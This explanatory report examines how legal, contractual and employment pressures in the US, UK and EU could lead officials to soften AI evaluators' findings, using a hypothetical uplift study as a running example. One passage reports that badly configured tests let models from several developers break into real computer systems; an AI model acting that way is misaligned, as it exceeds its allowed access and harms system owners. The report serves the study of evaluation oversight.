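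The challengers also argue that tenure is a form of property, which the government cannot take away without notice and a hearing. If they are right, an adviser at NIST who had already earned tenure would have a stronger claim than someone hired into the same job afterwards. The Congressional Research Service thinks this property right would be less clear if the schedule survives the broader challenges. Bednar considers the constitutional arguments serious but expects the Supreme Court to be hostile to them.

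Congress could limit the executive's power to reclassify posts by passing the Saving the Civil Service Act, a bill before the Congress that ends in January 2027, but the president could veto it.

### Dismissal under Article II

The administration has also dismissed career staff without using the schedule. It argues that Article II of the Constitution, which gives the president executive power, allows him to remove certain officials regardless of civil service laws.

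The appeal board accepted this argument on 20 March 2026, in a case brought by two immigration judges whom the Justice Department had fired. One of the board's administrative judges had ruled the other way in August 2025. Federal News Network's *Fired DOJ immigration judges granted rare full-court appellate hearing* (2026) reports that the board classified immigration judges as "inferior officers", a constitutional term for officials who hold significant authority under an agency head. That made them at-will employees, although they were career staff.

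The ruling would be hard to extend to an ordinary tester. The board stressed that immigration judges exercise independent judgment and make policy, according to Bloomberg Government's *Agency Judges' Job Protections Take Hit in Boost for Trump Power*. A tester at the US centre cannot make decisions that bind others. It would be easier to argue that the centre's director is an officer, though the centre's lack of regulatory power would weaken that argument too.

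At least two other judges have been less receptive. Judge Jesse Furman, a federal trial judge in New York, rejected the Article II argument in October 2026, warning that accepting it would "unsettle the very equilibrium of this nation's constitutional system" (Wagner, *Judge*, 2026). In December another judge allowed a fired immigration judge's lawsuit to go ahead (Wagner, *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration's Article II firing of immigration judge*, 2026). The decision of the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that reviews the board's rulings, will matter more to federal staff. In June its full bench took the rare step of agreeing to hear the case of the two immigration judges.

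### When a disputed finding counts as whistleblowing

An evaluator outside Schedule Policy/Career can use the federal whistleblower procedure, but it would not suit many disputes about a finding. President Jimmy Carter, quoted in the National Law Review, described the Special Counsel's task as protecting employees who "blow the whistle" on violations of laws, whereas an evaluator who reports an uplift of 40 points is not accusing any official of wrongdoing.

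The agency's lawyers would present the change from "substantial" to "some" as a scientific disagreement. They would be right if the team lead honestly thinks the confidence interval is too wide to support "substantial". An investigator with no training in statistics would have little reason to prefer the tester's word.

The tester has a better case if she can describe what an official did and what harm could follow. For example, he may have told her to delete the result obtained without safeguards, knowing that the Commerce Secretary would then think the model harmless, and left the public exposed to a danger the test had revealed. The edit to the text might be the same in a weaker case. The evidence that distinguishes the two is in emails, earlier drafts and meeting notes, so a tester who agrees to softer wording by phone may have no proof later.

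Defining terms before the test also helps. If the team had agreed in writing to call any uplift above 30 points "substantial", a superior who later changed the word would have to explain why he was departing from the rule. An outsider could then compare the change with that rule instead of judging the science from scratch. The tester could still lose, because the 30-point threshold was arbitrary and the interval includes lower values.

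### Are the appeal board and the Special Counsel still independent?

When Congress created the present system in 1978, a Senate report called for the board and the Special Counsel to be free from "any control or direction by the President", but neither can fairly be described that way any longer.

The board has three seats, and one party may hold no more than two of them. In August 2026 it had two Republican members and a vacancy, according to FedManager's *Senate Confirms Key Positions at MSPB, OSC, FLRA, and Other Agencies*. Trump had fired Cathy Harris, a Democratic member, in 2025. A federal appeals court upheld the firing that December, reasoning that the president can remove officials without cause at any agency with substantial power, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Wins Independent Agency Firing Fight at DC Circuit*.

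On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress cannot shield the heads of agencies exercising executive power from dismissal without cause. *The End of the Independent Agency*, a summary by the law firm Sidley, explains that the ruling overturned a 1935 precedent. The case concerned the Federal Trade Commission, but this and the earlier decision give board members little reason to feel secure in their jobs.

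Trump also fired the previous Special Counsel. His first choice of successor, Paul Ingrassia, withdrew amid Senate opposition, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Nominates Baldis to Replace Fired US Special Counsel* (2026). In August the Senate confirmed Charles Baldis, a former counsel to Senator Chuck Grassley. Baldis had already spent about a year as senior counsel to the office's acting head, according to the Office of Special Counsel's *Senate Confirms Charles Baldis as Special Counsel of OSC* (2026).

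Both agencies can still do their work. The board decided the immigration judges' case with two members, and the Special Counsel's office has a confirmed head with experience of its cases. In a routine dispute about a missed deadline, the officials' relationship with the president may hardly matter. It matters much more if the White House wanted the finding softened, because the officials hearing the complaint could lose their jobs for upholding it. They would not necessarily give in, but a tester deciding whether to object has to guess whether they would, and may guess pessimistically.

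### The test case for three federal employees

Suppose the novices' study took place at the US centre. The model is two weeks from release, and the Commerce Secretary is due to appear on stage with the company.

Suppose a tenured scientist refuses to make the three edits. Her superior can give the summary to somebody else that afternoon. He is unlikely to be able to dismiss her before the release, because he would first have to give notice, hear her reply and be ready to defend his reasons before the board. If he does dismiss her, she can appeal, and she can separately allege retaliation if her objection amounted to whistleblowing. She may wait a long time for a decision. The two immigration judges won their first ruling in August 2025, and ten months later they were still waiting for a hearing in the appeals court.

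A probationer who refuses the edits may be dismissed before the model is released, and would not have the tenured scientist's general right to contest the agency's reasons. He can go to the Special Counsel if he was in a covered post, but an argument with his team lead about one adjective will probably not be enough. He would have a better case if he had stated in writing, before anyone acted against him, what danger the edits would hide, but doing so may also make the centre more likely to dismiss him.

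The third employee is a supervisory policy adviser at NIST who prepares the Secretary's briefing and whose post is on the June list. If she leaves "substantial" in the briefing, the agency can dismiss her almost at once. She cannot appeal to the board or complain to the Special Counsel, and the same agency or department will handle any claim of retaliation. She can avoid this risk by changing "substantial" to "some". Even if the tenured scientist's report is unchanged, the Secretary will probably read only the briefing.

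## How free are evaluators in Britain, the European Union and elsewhere to report?

The Civil Service Code, the ethical code for British government officials, requires UK AISI's civil servants to tell ministers the truth but bars them from telling the public without permission. An evaluator there therefore has strong grounds for refusing to mislead a minister, but hardly any for disclosing findings to the public without permission.

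### The duty to give honest advice

The Prime Minister issues the Code, which forms part of each civil servant's contract, according to *The Civil Service Code*, a guide by the Civil Service Commission. The Commission hears complaints under the Code. Section 7 of the *Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010* provides that the Code must require officials to assist the government of the day, whatever its politics, and to act with integrity, honesty, objectivity and impartiality, so a minister could not drop the duty of honesty without a change in the law.

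*The Civil Service code*, published by the UK government, requires civil servants to set out the facts truthfully and correct errors as soon as possible. They must not "deceive or knowingly mislead ministers, Parliament or others". When advising ministers, they must work from the evidence, take account of expert advice and not ignore inconvenient facts. A footnote adds that professional conduct includes attention to the ethical standards of their profession, so a scientist could fairly cite its norms for reporting a confidence interval.

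These duties also apply to the officials who handle a finding after the tester. A department official who left the 40-point result out of a briefing because the minister would dislike it would break the Code, even if the tester's own report was complete. Special advisers, the political appointees who work for ministers, are exempt from the Code's requirements of objectivity and impartiality, as the 2010 Act allows. They may therefore argue for the most convenient reading of a wide confidence interval, but they must still be honest about it.

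The Code also requires officials to serve the government loyally and to the best of their ability. Once ministers have made a decision, officials must not frustrate it by declining to act. A tester can argue bluntly for publication before the minister decides, but if the minister decides against it, the tester has to accept the decision or leave.

### Who decides what the public hears

Under the Code, civil servants must not disclose official information without authority, and they need ministerial authorisation for any contact with the media. The ban on disclosure continues after they leave the civil service, so a tester who resigns over a suppressed finding cannot take it to a newspaper without breaking the Code. Civil servants must also handle information "as openly as possible within the legal framework". A tester could cite this duty in an argument with her superiors, but it doesn't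 give her the power to publish.

The institute nevertheless recruits scientists partly by offering them the chance to publish. The AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist, AISI*, an advert from spring 2026, includes publishing technical reports and academic papers among the duties of the post. Its *Misuse Red Team*, with a September 2026 deadline, advertises for people to attack models' safeguards. Research scientists on that team are responsible for "owning the conclusions", and the team shares its findings with AI companies, senior British officials and other governments. The advert does not list the public as a recipient, although it offers "opportunities to publish".

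An opportunity to publish is weaker than a right to publish. The UK government promised "publicly accountable evaluations" in the institute's founding paper and undertook to share findings "appropriately" with several groups, including the public, but it did not specify who would judge what was appropriate. This may not matter while a scientist's papers are published routinely, but it does when someone senior objects to one.

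The institute also has its own reasons to keep ministers' support. The AI Security Institute's *Strategy Lead*, another job advert from 2026, says the institute needs "strong backing from ministers" to influence how companies develop AI. A head of the institute could reasonably decide to give way on the wording of one report to keep that backing for the next.

In October 2025 a Cabinet Office minister clarified the rules on public speaking and said it was "important for civil servants to speak in public" about their own responsibilities (Markson, 2025, *Think tank welcomes 'relaxation' of rules on civil servants speaking in public*). The Institute for Government, a think tank, had been campaigning against internal guidance that banned senior officials from speaking at certain events. The clarification may make it easier for an evaluator to give a conference talk about published work. It is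 unlikely to help an evaluator who wants to describe a result that a minister has withheld, because the Code's rules on disclosure and the media still apply.

### Evidence to Parliament

Parliament could ask testers directly what they found. Its select committees, which examine the work of departments, now regularly take evidence from civil servants, according to the House of Lords Constitution Committee's *The accountability of civil servants*. But the government's guidance for officials who appear, the *2014 Osmotherly Rules* (2014), says they give evidence "on behalf of their Ministers and under their directions". The October 2014 version is the current one, according to the UK government's *Departmental evidence and response to select committees* (2010).

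Ministers also have the final say on whether a committee can hear from a particular official, Richard Vize wrote in Civil Service World, a trade publication. Alice Lilly of the Institute for Government told him that under the rules, officials should give facts and explain policy but not discuss its merits. The reasoning is that ministers answer to Parliament and officials answer to ministers. If officials disagreed with ministers in public, ministers would have less reason to trust them, and their private conversations could become less frank.

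Parliament has never endorsed the rules, so a committee can argue that they do not limit what it may ask. This argument does little to help a witness whose employer wrote the rules.

Suppose a committee has heard about the novices' study and calls the tester who ran it. If a member asks whether the minister was right to withhold the report, she should decline to answer, because the question is about the merits of a decision. If a member asks how many novices succeeded with the model and how many without it, that is a question of fact. She can refuse to answer if the minister has directed her not to discuss unpublished work, but she cannot claim that the model made no difference, because the Code forbids her to mislead Parliament. A precise question therefore puts much more pressure on the department than a general one about whether the model is safe. However, the committee would first have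 to know that the study existed, and the minister could still send someone else.

Moving the institute out of its department would not automatically remove this restriction. The Osmotherly Rules apply the same principles to staff of arm's-length public bodies, even though these staff are not normally civil servants.

### Complaining under the Code

A tester whose superior tells her to write something misleading should first raise the instruction with her line manager or someone else in the management chain. If that would be difficult, she can go to a nominated officer, an official the department has appointed to advise staff on the Code. The department must consider her concern and make sure nobody penalises her for raising it.

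If the reply does not satisfy her, she can take the matter to the Civil Service Commission under section 9 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010. Her complaint must be that someone is requiring her to breach the Code, or that another civil servant is breaching it. The department, and any civil servant whose conduct is at issue, must give the Commission the information it reasonably requires.

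Ministers are not on that list, and a minister's decision to withhold a report does not count as a breach of the Code by a civil servant. If the minister orders a civil servant to write a false statement, however, she can complain that she is being required to break the Code. The Commission can then recommend a solution, but the section does not let it impose one.

Timing is another difficulty. Under the Code, the Commission will consider taking a complaint directly, but in its guidance, last updated in August 2026, the Commission tells civil servants to complete their employer's internal procedure first. Each employer's procedure has several stages, so a tester with two weeks until a model's release will probably not reach the Commission in time.

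Few complaints under the Code are investigated. The Civil Service Commission (2025) received 120 appeals in 2024–25, all of which fell outside its legal remit. Its chief executive, Kate Owen (2025), in *Reflecting on our work as 2025 ends*, reported 196 out-of-scope complaints between January and November 2025, up from 134 the year before. The Commission investigated no in-scope complaints in that period or in 2024. The record was only slightly better in 2022–23, when the Commission found that at least 63 of 85 complaints were outside its remit, according to Civil Service World's *Just 2.5% of civil service code appeals made last year were valid*.

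Most of the out-of-scope complaints concerned personnel matters or did not come from civil servants, a Commission spokesperson told Civil Service World, so these figures should not be read as hundreds of silenced officials. The absence of valid complaints is harder to interpret. Departments may settle genuine disputes internally, officials may give up before the last stage, or superiors may rarely ask anyone to mislead a minister. The Institute for Government notes that the annual survey of civil servants includes questions about their knowledge of the Code and their confidence in how departments handle complaints. Those answers could be more informative than the complaint figures, because officials who decided not to complain can also respond to the survey.

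The exclusion of personnel matters could be a particular problem for evaluators. If a superior punished a tester by moving her to a duller project, her complaint would look like a personnel matter, even though it arose from a dispute about evidence.

When the procedure fails and a civil servant feels unable to carry out an instruction, the Code requires them to resign. But the Commission accepts complaints only from serving civil servants, so a tester who resigns in protest loses the right to complain to it and still may not disclose the finding.

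The Code adds that the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, Britain's whistleblowing law, "may also apply in some circumstances". A tester would need to know whether the Act covers a dispute over the wording of a result before relying on it to take her complaint outside the department.

### When a British evaluator can challenge a dismissal

An employee in Great Britain who is unfairly dismissed can bring a claim to an employment tribunal, but ordinary claims require at least two years' service. This requirement falls to six months on 1 January 2027 under the Employment Rights Act 2025, according to the UK government's guide for employees, *Unfair dismissal rights*. The same change applies to the right to request written reasons for a dismissal, which would be useful to a tester who suspected that the stated reason was not the real one.

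Which rule applies depends on the date the employment ends. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, this is usually when notice runs out or a fixed term expires without renewal. People who joined in 2025 or the first half of 2026 will therefore all gain the right on New Year's Day. The table applies the rule to two hypothetical testers.

| Started work | Employment ends | Length of service | Ordinary unfair dismissal claim? |
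|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2026 | 31 December 2026 | 10 months | No |
| 1 March 2026 | 4 January 2027 | 10 months | Yes |
| 1 September 2026 | 1 February 2027 | 5 months | No |
| 1 September 2026 | 15 March 2027 | 6 months | Yes |

This is a large change for a young institute that recruits continually. A new scientist will now wait six months, instead of two years, for ordinary protection against dismissal. From her first day, she is protected against discrimination and against dismissal for certain reasons that the law treats as automatically unfair. If her superiors dismissed her in her fourth month over a finding, she would have to fit her case into one of those categories.

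Unfair dismissal could also cost employers more. The government is removing the limit on the main compensation award, including the cap of 52 weeks' pay, according to *ERA 2025 further details on changes to unfair dismissal protections*, a briefing by the law firm Browne Jacobson. That gives a department more reason to be careful about dismissing a scientist on £145,000, the institute's top advertised salary.

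The 2025 Act also removes ministers' power to change the qualifying period by regulations, so a future government could not easily lengthen it. In the United States, by contrast, President Trump used an executive order to take appeal rights away from thousands of policy staff.

A claim would still come too late to affect a model's release. The employee must first notify Acas, the public conciliation service, usually within three months less a day. Acas then offers to help settle the dispute, and if that fails, the employee has at least another month to file a claim. As with an American appeal, the case would concern the tester's job and would not change the wording of the report.

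### Fixed terms and loans at UK AISI

The institute often recruited its early staff for limited periods. In a 2024 advert, the AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, offered senior research scientists a temporary post, a loan or a secondment lasting 12 to 24 months. It labelled the temporary post "not fair and open", which means the department was recruiting outside the normal open competition.

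The Civil Service Commission allows such exceptions when a department needs scarce skills for a fixed period. Its *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* describes one request from the institute's parent department. These exceptions help a new body hire good people quickly, but those people soon have to think about their next job. Under the old two-year rule, a scientist on a 12-month term would have left before she could bring an ordinary claim.

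Neither of the two scientist adverts from 2026 gives an end date, and the one from the spring refers to fair and open competition. This suggests the institute now offers its scientists longer-lasting posts, though a few adverts cannot show how many of its staff have them. It still advertises some short contracts. The AI Security Institute's *Research Assistant*, from May 2026, offered six months on a team that studies how AI systems influence people, and was aimed at recent master's graduates and doctoral students who want a research career.

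British law treats not renewing a fixed-term contract as a dismissal. From January 2027 the department will need a fair reason not to renew the contract of anyone with six months' service, so a manager cannot simply wait for a difficult scientist's term to end. The research assistant gains much less from this because she reaches six months' service only as her contract expires, and the department could plausibly argue that the end of the project was a fair reason. She may also care more about getting a reference and being listed as an author than about going to a tribunal.

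A civil servant on loan from another department is in a better position than either of them. The two departments and the civil servant agree the terms of the loan in advance, including the grade he will return to. If he falls out with his superiors at the institute, he may lose interesting work, but he should still have a job in government.

Cutting pay could be a less visible way to put pressure on evaluators than dismissing them. The salary at the institute's top level is £145,000, including a £70,395 "technical allowance" on top of the civil service base rate. It is unclear from the job adverts whether managers can reduce the allowance while someone stays in the same post. If they can, they could cut a scientist's pay at this level by almost half.

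These rights belong mainly to employees. The AI Security Institute's *Careers* page also mentions secondments and consulting contracts, but only serving civil servants can complain to the Commission under the Code.

### The novices' study in London

Suppose UK AISI ran the novices' study and the tester is a scientist who joined on 1 March 2026. Her superior wants the same three edits: change "substantial" to "some", put the confidence interval first, and move the result obtained without safeguards to an annex.

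The strength of her case depends on who would be misled. If officials want the edits so that the minister will not notice the danger before he appears on stage with the company, her case is strong. Each sentence would still be true, but together they could mislead him, and the Code forbids officials to knowingly mislead ministers. She could offer to accept the first two edits if the briefing gives the success rates with and without the model, so that the minister can judge whether "some" is a fair word. If her superior refused to include the figures too, he would find it much harder to describe the dispute as one about style.

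Her case is weaker if the minister has read the full report and wants the softer version for publication, because then nobody is misleading him. She can still object that the published text would mislead "others", whom the Code also protects, but she would have to show that the report as a whole gives a false impression. Her superior can answer that the interval is wide and that anyone can read the annex.

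If the minister reads the full report and publishes nothing, the evaluator has almost no case. The minister has received honest advice and made a decision, which the Civil Service Code requires the evaluator to respect. She can insist that the department keep her original draft, because civil servants must keep accurate official records. A later inquiry could then establish what the minister knew.

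In any of these situations, her manager can take her off the report. If he dismisses her, she can bring an ordinary unfair dismissal claim only if her job ends after the new year.

### The EU AI Office and other national bodies

None of this British law protects evaluators at the EU AI Office. They work within the European Commission, so their freedom to report depends on EU staff law and their contracts. Both the Office and its British counterpart sit inside an executive that may have political reasons to prefer a milder finding.

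Suppose an AI Office evaluator on a time-limited contract receives the same request for three edits. If the managers who want the edits also decide whether to renew her contract, her incentives resemble those of the research assistant in London, and a formal duty of honesty might not make her refuse. She would be safer if somebody outside that chain of command could hear her complaint before the contract ended.

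A national body that works through a university or research institute may be further from ministers, but its evaluators' protection depends on who employs them, which an institute's name or partnerships may not reveal. In May 2024, for example, Britain and Canada announced a partnership that would allow secondments between their institutes, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). The announcement does not identify the employer of the Canadian institute's own staff, so it does not show whether they have a civil servant's duties and protections.

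## Are contractors freer to report than government employees?

Most of the rules that keep civil servants quiet do not apply to contractors. A scientist at a private testing firm owes the minister no loyalty, and the Civil Service Code does not stop her from talking to a newspaper. But her firm's contract may give the government ownership of her results, and the firm probably wants another contract. She is often no freer to speak publicly than the official who receives her work, and she has less influence over what the minister reads.

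### What evaluation bodies buy

The British government was paying for outside research before UK AISI opened. In September 2023 it gave Faculty, a London AI consultancy, a two-month contract worth £487,325 without competition, citing a "unique capability" (Contracts Finder, 2023, the official register). In January 2024 DSIT, the institute's parent department, awarded Faculty £1,054,475 for three months of research on subjects including jailbreaks and spear-phishing (fraud using messages tailored to the victim) (DSIT, 2024). In November 2024 Faculty began a third contract, worth £298,630, to map the safeguards of "selected closed-source advanced AI systems" for DSIT.

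Pattern Labs, an American security firm, won a £459,000 contract from DSIT in September 2024 to design tests of dangerous capabilities and comment on the department's own tests. The firm's team was to meet one of the institute's researchers every week, according to the contract text quoted by PublicTechnology, a trade news site. DSIT also paid the company Smarter Society £2.3 million to run a fund for outside evaluations (DSIT, 2025). In another notice, DSIT sought a supplier to recruit participants for about 20 uplift studies. One firm might therefore recruit the people in the novices' study and a second might design the task before anyone at the institute writes about the result.

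The EU AI Office buys evaluations on a larger scale. Its €9.08 million tender has six lots, five of them for specific risks such as cyber offence and loss of control. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* cites Articles 89, 92 and 93 of the AI Act as the authority for this outside help. A consortium led by the research organisation FAR.AI won the lot on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. One member, SecureBio (2026), had already won an award for biological evaluations from the US centre. If two governments reach the same conclusion using tests from one designer, their agreement is weaker evidence than if the tests had been designed independently.

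### How a contract shapes a report

Under an order form that AISI agreed with Faculty, AISI owns the intellectual property in the work. Faculty has a perpetual licence to use it, but must tell AISI first, and AISI can refuse. A firm could perhaps argue that nobody owns a bare fact, such as how many novices succeeded.

Confidentiality terms can leave contractors no freer to report than government employees. The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender calls for new evaluation tools that are "private to the Commission". This secrecy is reasonable, because a developer who saw a test in advance could train a model to pass it. But a contractor defending a disputed result in public could not show anyone how she had obtained it.

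A government customer may also have the right to terminate for convenience, which means ending a contract without alleging fault. An official who dislikes a supplier's findings will seldom need to use it, because the contracts are short enough to let them run out. Faculty's three contracts lasted between two and five months. The supplier cannot then count on more work. The Crown Commercial Service's *DPS Core Terms* (2020), the standard terms of a purchasing agreement similar to the one the institute uses, guarantee suppliers no quantity or value of work.

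How much a firm fears losing the next contract depends on how easily the government could replace it. The research group Rethink Priorities beat 17 other bidders for a contract in July 2025, according to DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025). A supplier with a "unique capability" is harder to replace, so it can be blunt with less risk. But its directors control that bargaining power, and they may prefer to use it to negotiate a higher price.

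Outside employment can make candour easier when the contract is for a public document. UK AISI runs the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report, a public review of the science chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. DSIT's *International Resource* (2025) sought an outside organisation to employ and pay the specialists who would deliver the next edition. Those specialists would not be civil servants, and because the public expects the report, a department that shelved it would have to explain why. The public has no similar expectation of seeing the results of a pre-release test of one model.

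### US protection for contractors' staff

Section 4712 of Title 41 of the U.S. Code bars federal contractors, subcontractors and grantees from dismissing, demoting or otherwise punishing employees for certain disclosures. The employee must reasonably believe the information is evidence of serious misuse of federal money or a federal contract, a related breach of law, or "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". An evaluator would probably rely on the danger to the public, which does not have to arise from the contract. Opponents would dispute that the danger is "specific", because novices who complete a stand-in task have not made a weapon.

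The disclosure must also go to someone on the statute's list, which includes members of Congress, representatives of congressional committees, inspectors general, the Government Accountability Office, law enforcement and the courts. The list also includes managers at the firm who deal with misconduct, and the federal employee who oversees the contract. An email reporting the finding to the centre's contract manager could therefore count as a protected disclosure. Journalists are not on the list, so the section does not protect an employee who takes the finding to the press.

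The ban on retaliation still applies if a government official asked the firm to punish the employee, unless the official gave a mandatory order that was within his authority. She can complain to the agency's inspector general, who normally has 180 days to report on the complaint. The head of the agency then has 30 days to decide, and can order the firm to reinstate her with back pay. For the US centre, the agency head would presumably be the Commerce Secretary, whom the finding may have embarrassed. If the agency head refuses, or 210 days pass without an order, she can sue the firm in federal court and ask for a jury. In this respect she is better protected than NIST's at-will policy advisers, who have no such right to sue.

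Section 4712 protects a contractor's employees from reprisals, but it does not protect the firm in the same way. It does not oblige the centre to renew a contract, so an official can let the contract lapse and leave the firm with no work for the employee who reported. A consultant who deals with the centre as an individual may have trouble showing that he is anyone's employee.

The section does not cover intelligence agencies or disclosures by their contractors' staff about those agencies' activities, and it gives nobody a right to reveal classified information. These exceptions matter more now that the White House has ordered a classified process for testing cyber capabilities.

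In Britain, a supplier's employee who claims unfair dismissal has to bring the claim against the supplier, even if it was a government department that wanted softer wording in a report. The FAR.AI consortium is made up of several organisations, so two people working on the same EU contract may have different rights if their employers are in different countries.

### When the supplier also works for AI companies

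Faculty does not build its own models. It resells other companies' models, notably OpenAI's, and advises customers on using them, according to the Guardian article *AI firm with government ties is developing military drone tech* (Jolly, 2025). Eight weeks before that article was published, Faculty started mapping the safeguards of closed-source systems for UK AISI. The contract description does not name the systems, but OpenAI's main models are closed-source, so Faculty may have been looking for weaknesses in a product it sells. That would be a conflict of interest even if it did not affect the results, and neither the contract notice nor the press coverage shows that it did.

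Faculty's van der Lem later told Sifted, a start-up news site, that after the Guardian article, "lots of people got in touch and treated it as an advert." He was answering concerns about Faculty's military work and government ties, and in that reply he did not address the sale of OpenAI's models.

The firm also had a lot of other government business to protect. It held at least £26.6 million of public contracts, according to the Morning Star's *Concerns over tech consultancy with NHS contracts simultaneously developing drone AI*. Its three contracts for AI safety research come to about £1.84 million. A director deciding whether to displease a minister would also have to consider the firm's health and education work.

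Pattern Labs, now called Irregular (*Introducing Frontier AI Security*), has closer ties to the developers. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that OpenAI cited the firm's evaluations in the safety documents for several models, including GPT-5, and that both Anthropic and the British government used its framework for assessing cyber risk. In 2026 it emerged that badly configured tests by Irregular had allowed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta to break into real computer systems. A spokesperson would not tell The Record whether other clients had been affected (*Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*), but said that the firm was still investigating and that there were "no current open issues". The firm was also writing guidance on running such tests securely.

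Irregular may have had good legal reasons for saying so little, and a security firm that talks about its clients will lose them. But a government that hires the same firm needs to know what the firm has learned about those clients' models, which the firm may have promised not to disclose.

Excluding every supplier with AI clients would rule out much of the relevant expertise, because most people who know how to attack a frontier model learned by working on one. A firm with three large developers as customers can also withstand losing one more easily than a firm that depends on a single developer.

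### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on whether paying inspectors differently makes them more honest comes from a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Factories there had to hire and pay a private auditor to measure their pollution. They paid about 24,000 rupees on average, well below the roughly 40,000 that a proper audit cost at a typical plant, so many auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

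The researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups of almost equal size. Nothing changed for the control group. In the other, they assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor. In the second year the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

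Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the legal limit. They reported that only 7% of control plants exceeded the limit for soot and dust, while repeat measurements showed that 59% did. The new arrangements made auditors about 80% less likely to falsely report compliance. Audit firms that worked in both groups at once reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come simply from recruiting more honest firms.

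The factories then cut their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants, although the share of readings within the legal limit hardly moved. A few very dirty control plants account for part of this effect, which drops to 0.11 when the researchers cap the most extreme 1% of readings. They introduced the reforms together, so they cannot tell how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but that comparison was not randomised.

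Evaluation bodies already have part of the Gujarat reform, since the government, rather than the AI company, pays for the tests. This removes the main conflict of interest only if the government wants accurate results. Gujarat's regulator helped design the experiment, but a department that would prefer a mild report could pick a lenient firm, because it also chooses the supplier. Assigning suppliers at random would prevent that, but it requires a pool of competent firms. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, whereas the British government has twice awarded Faculty contracts without competition, publicly indicating that no other supplier was ready to do the work.

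Repeat checks would work well for automated tests, because a second team can put the same thousand harmful requests to the same version of a model and count the refusals. They would work badly for the novices' study, because with only 30 people in each group, two honest teams that ran it separately would get results more than ten percentage points apart about half the time. Bonuses based on such comparisons would mostly reward luck. A second team could still reread the first team's data and check whether "substantial" was a fair summary. DSIT has commissioned an outside review of the institute's methods for assessing risk, but that review will not show whether somebody softened a particular report.

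The fall in pollution is the result least likely to carry over to AI evaluation. Gujarat's regulator could close a factory or have its electricity cut off, and about a tenth of the plants had lost a utility connection in the year before the study. The British and American evaluation bodies have no comparable power over a developer, so more honest reports would not necessarily lead to safer models. The EU is closer to Gujarat in this respect, because its contractors help the AI Office monitor compliance with a law.

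### The test case for a contractor's employee

Suppose the US centre had hired a private firm to run the novices' study. The firm's scientist reports that the model gives substantial help. Two weeks before the release, an official at the centre calls the firm's director, instead of the scientist, to ask for the three edits. The director, whose contract ends next month, can make the changes himself that evening.

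Her safest option is to send the original figures and a plain statement of the danger to the federal employee who manages the contract. The statute protects reports to that employee, and also to the inspector general, whom she could tell instead if the contract manager turns out to be the official who wanted the edits. If the director dismisses her for reporting, she has a claim against the firm, even if he proves that the centre asked him to do it. She would still be waiting for the inspector general's report months after the model went on sale. If the centre does not renew the contract and the firm closes her team, she would have to show that the firm had singled her out and that lack of money was not the reason.

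In London the same scientist could not rely on that statute, but her contract might let her meet UK AISI's researchers directly. If she meets one every week, as the Pattern Labs team did, she can show him the success rates before her director edits the report. The director can then no longer keep the figures from the institute by changing the report. The UK AISI researcher, unlike the director, is also bound by the Civil Service Code.

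## What changes when evaluators come from AI companies and may return to them?

UK AISI and the US centre have both hired senior staff who used to work for AI developers, but there is no documented case of a developer lending a current employee to either body. Someone who has left a company for a government post depends on the government for her salary, although she may hope to go back. An employee on loan still has a job to return to, so she has less to fear from a minister and more to fear from the company.

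### Hires and loans

Markson reports in *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* that Jade Leung was governance lead at OpenAI until 2023, when she left to become UK AISI's chief technology officer. Irving, the institute's chief scientist, recounts in *Why I joined AISI* that he led teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before taking a government job. Paul Christiano at the US centre also came from OpenAI. All three had left their companies, so they were hired rather than seconded.

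Other parts of the British government do take people on loan. Shone's (2026) investigation for the news site openDemocracy, *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute*, found that the Tony Blair Institute and the Ellison Institute of Technology had both sent senior staff to DSIT, which was then UK AISI's parent department. Faculty, an AI consultancy that has sold research to UK AISI, had also placed someone in the department. None of the three builds the frontier models that UK AISI tests.

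In one of Shone's cases, the Tony Blair Institute hired the senior official who led the government's AI programme, then seconded them straight back to the same job. This arrangement may be a way around Britain's rules to stop former civil servants from exploiting their government connections. In principle, an AI developer could also hire a government evaluator and second them straight back to their old job.

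A company can also pay for people to work in government without sending its own employees. *DSIT collaborates with Meta and Anthropic to modernise government services* (Dunton, 2026) reports that Meta put up $1 million for a group of "AI fellows" to spend a year building open-source tools for public services. Those fellows do not evaluate models.

The lack of any documented staff loan from an AI company to UK AISI is fairly weak evidence that none has happened. Some companies offered staff when the institute opened in 2023. In March 2025, a minister said that individual units within DSIT arranged secondments and held the data on them (Parallel Parliament, *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*, 2025), so an outsider would have to ask the right unit. According to Computer Weekly, the government has since decided to disband DSIT and is setting up a new Department for Business,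 Innovation, Science and Trade. That could make the old records harder to trace.

### Why governments want company staff

Most people who know how to train a frontier model or build its safeguards work for a small number of companies. Someone who has built a safeguard has a good idea of where it will break. Scott Kupor, OPM's director, makes the broader case for bringing in people from business. In *Pounding the Rock at OPM* (2026), he pointed out that federal employees are less than 2% of the American workforce and complained that government had forced people to choose between a public career and a private one.

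Being on loan from a company could also make an evaluator more candid with ministers. A career scientist who annoys the Commerce Secretary risks losing her only job, while a secondee can return to a company that probably pays her more. This advantage is greatest when the bad news is about another company's model.

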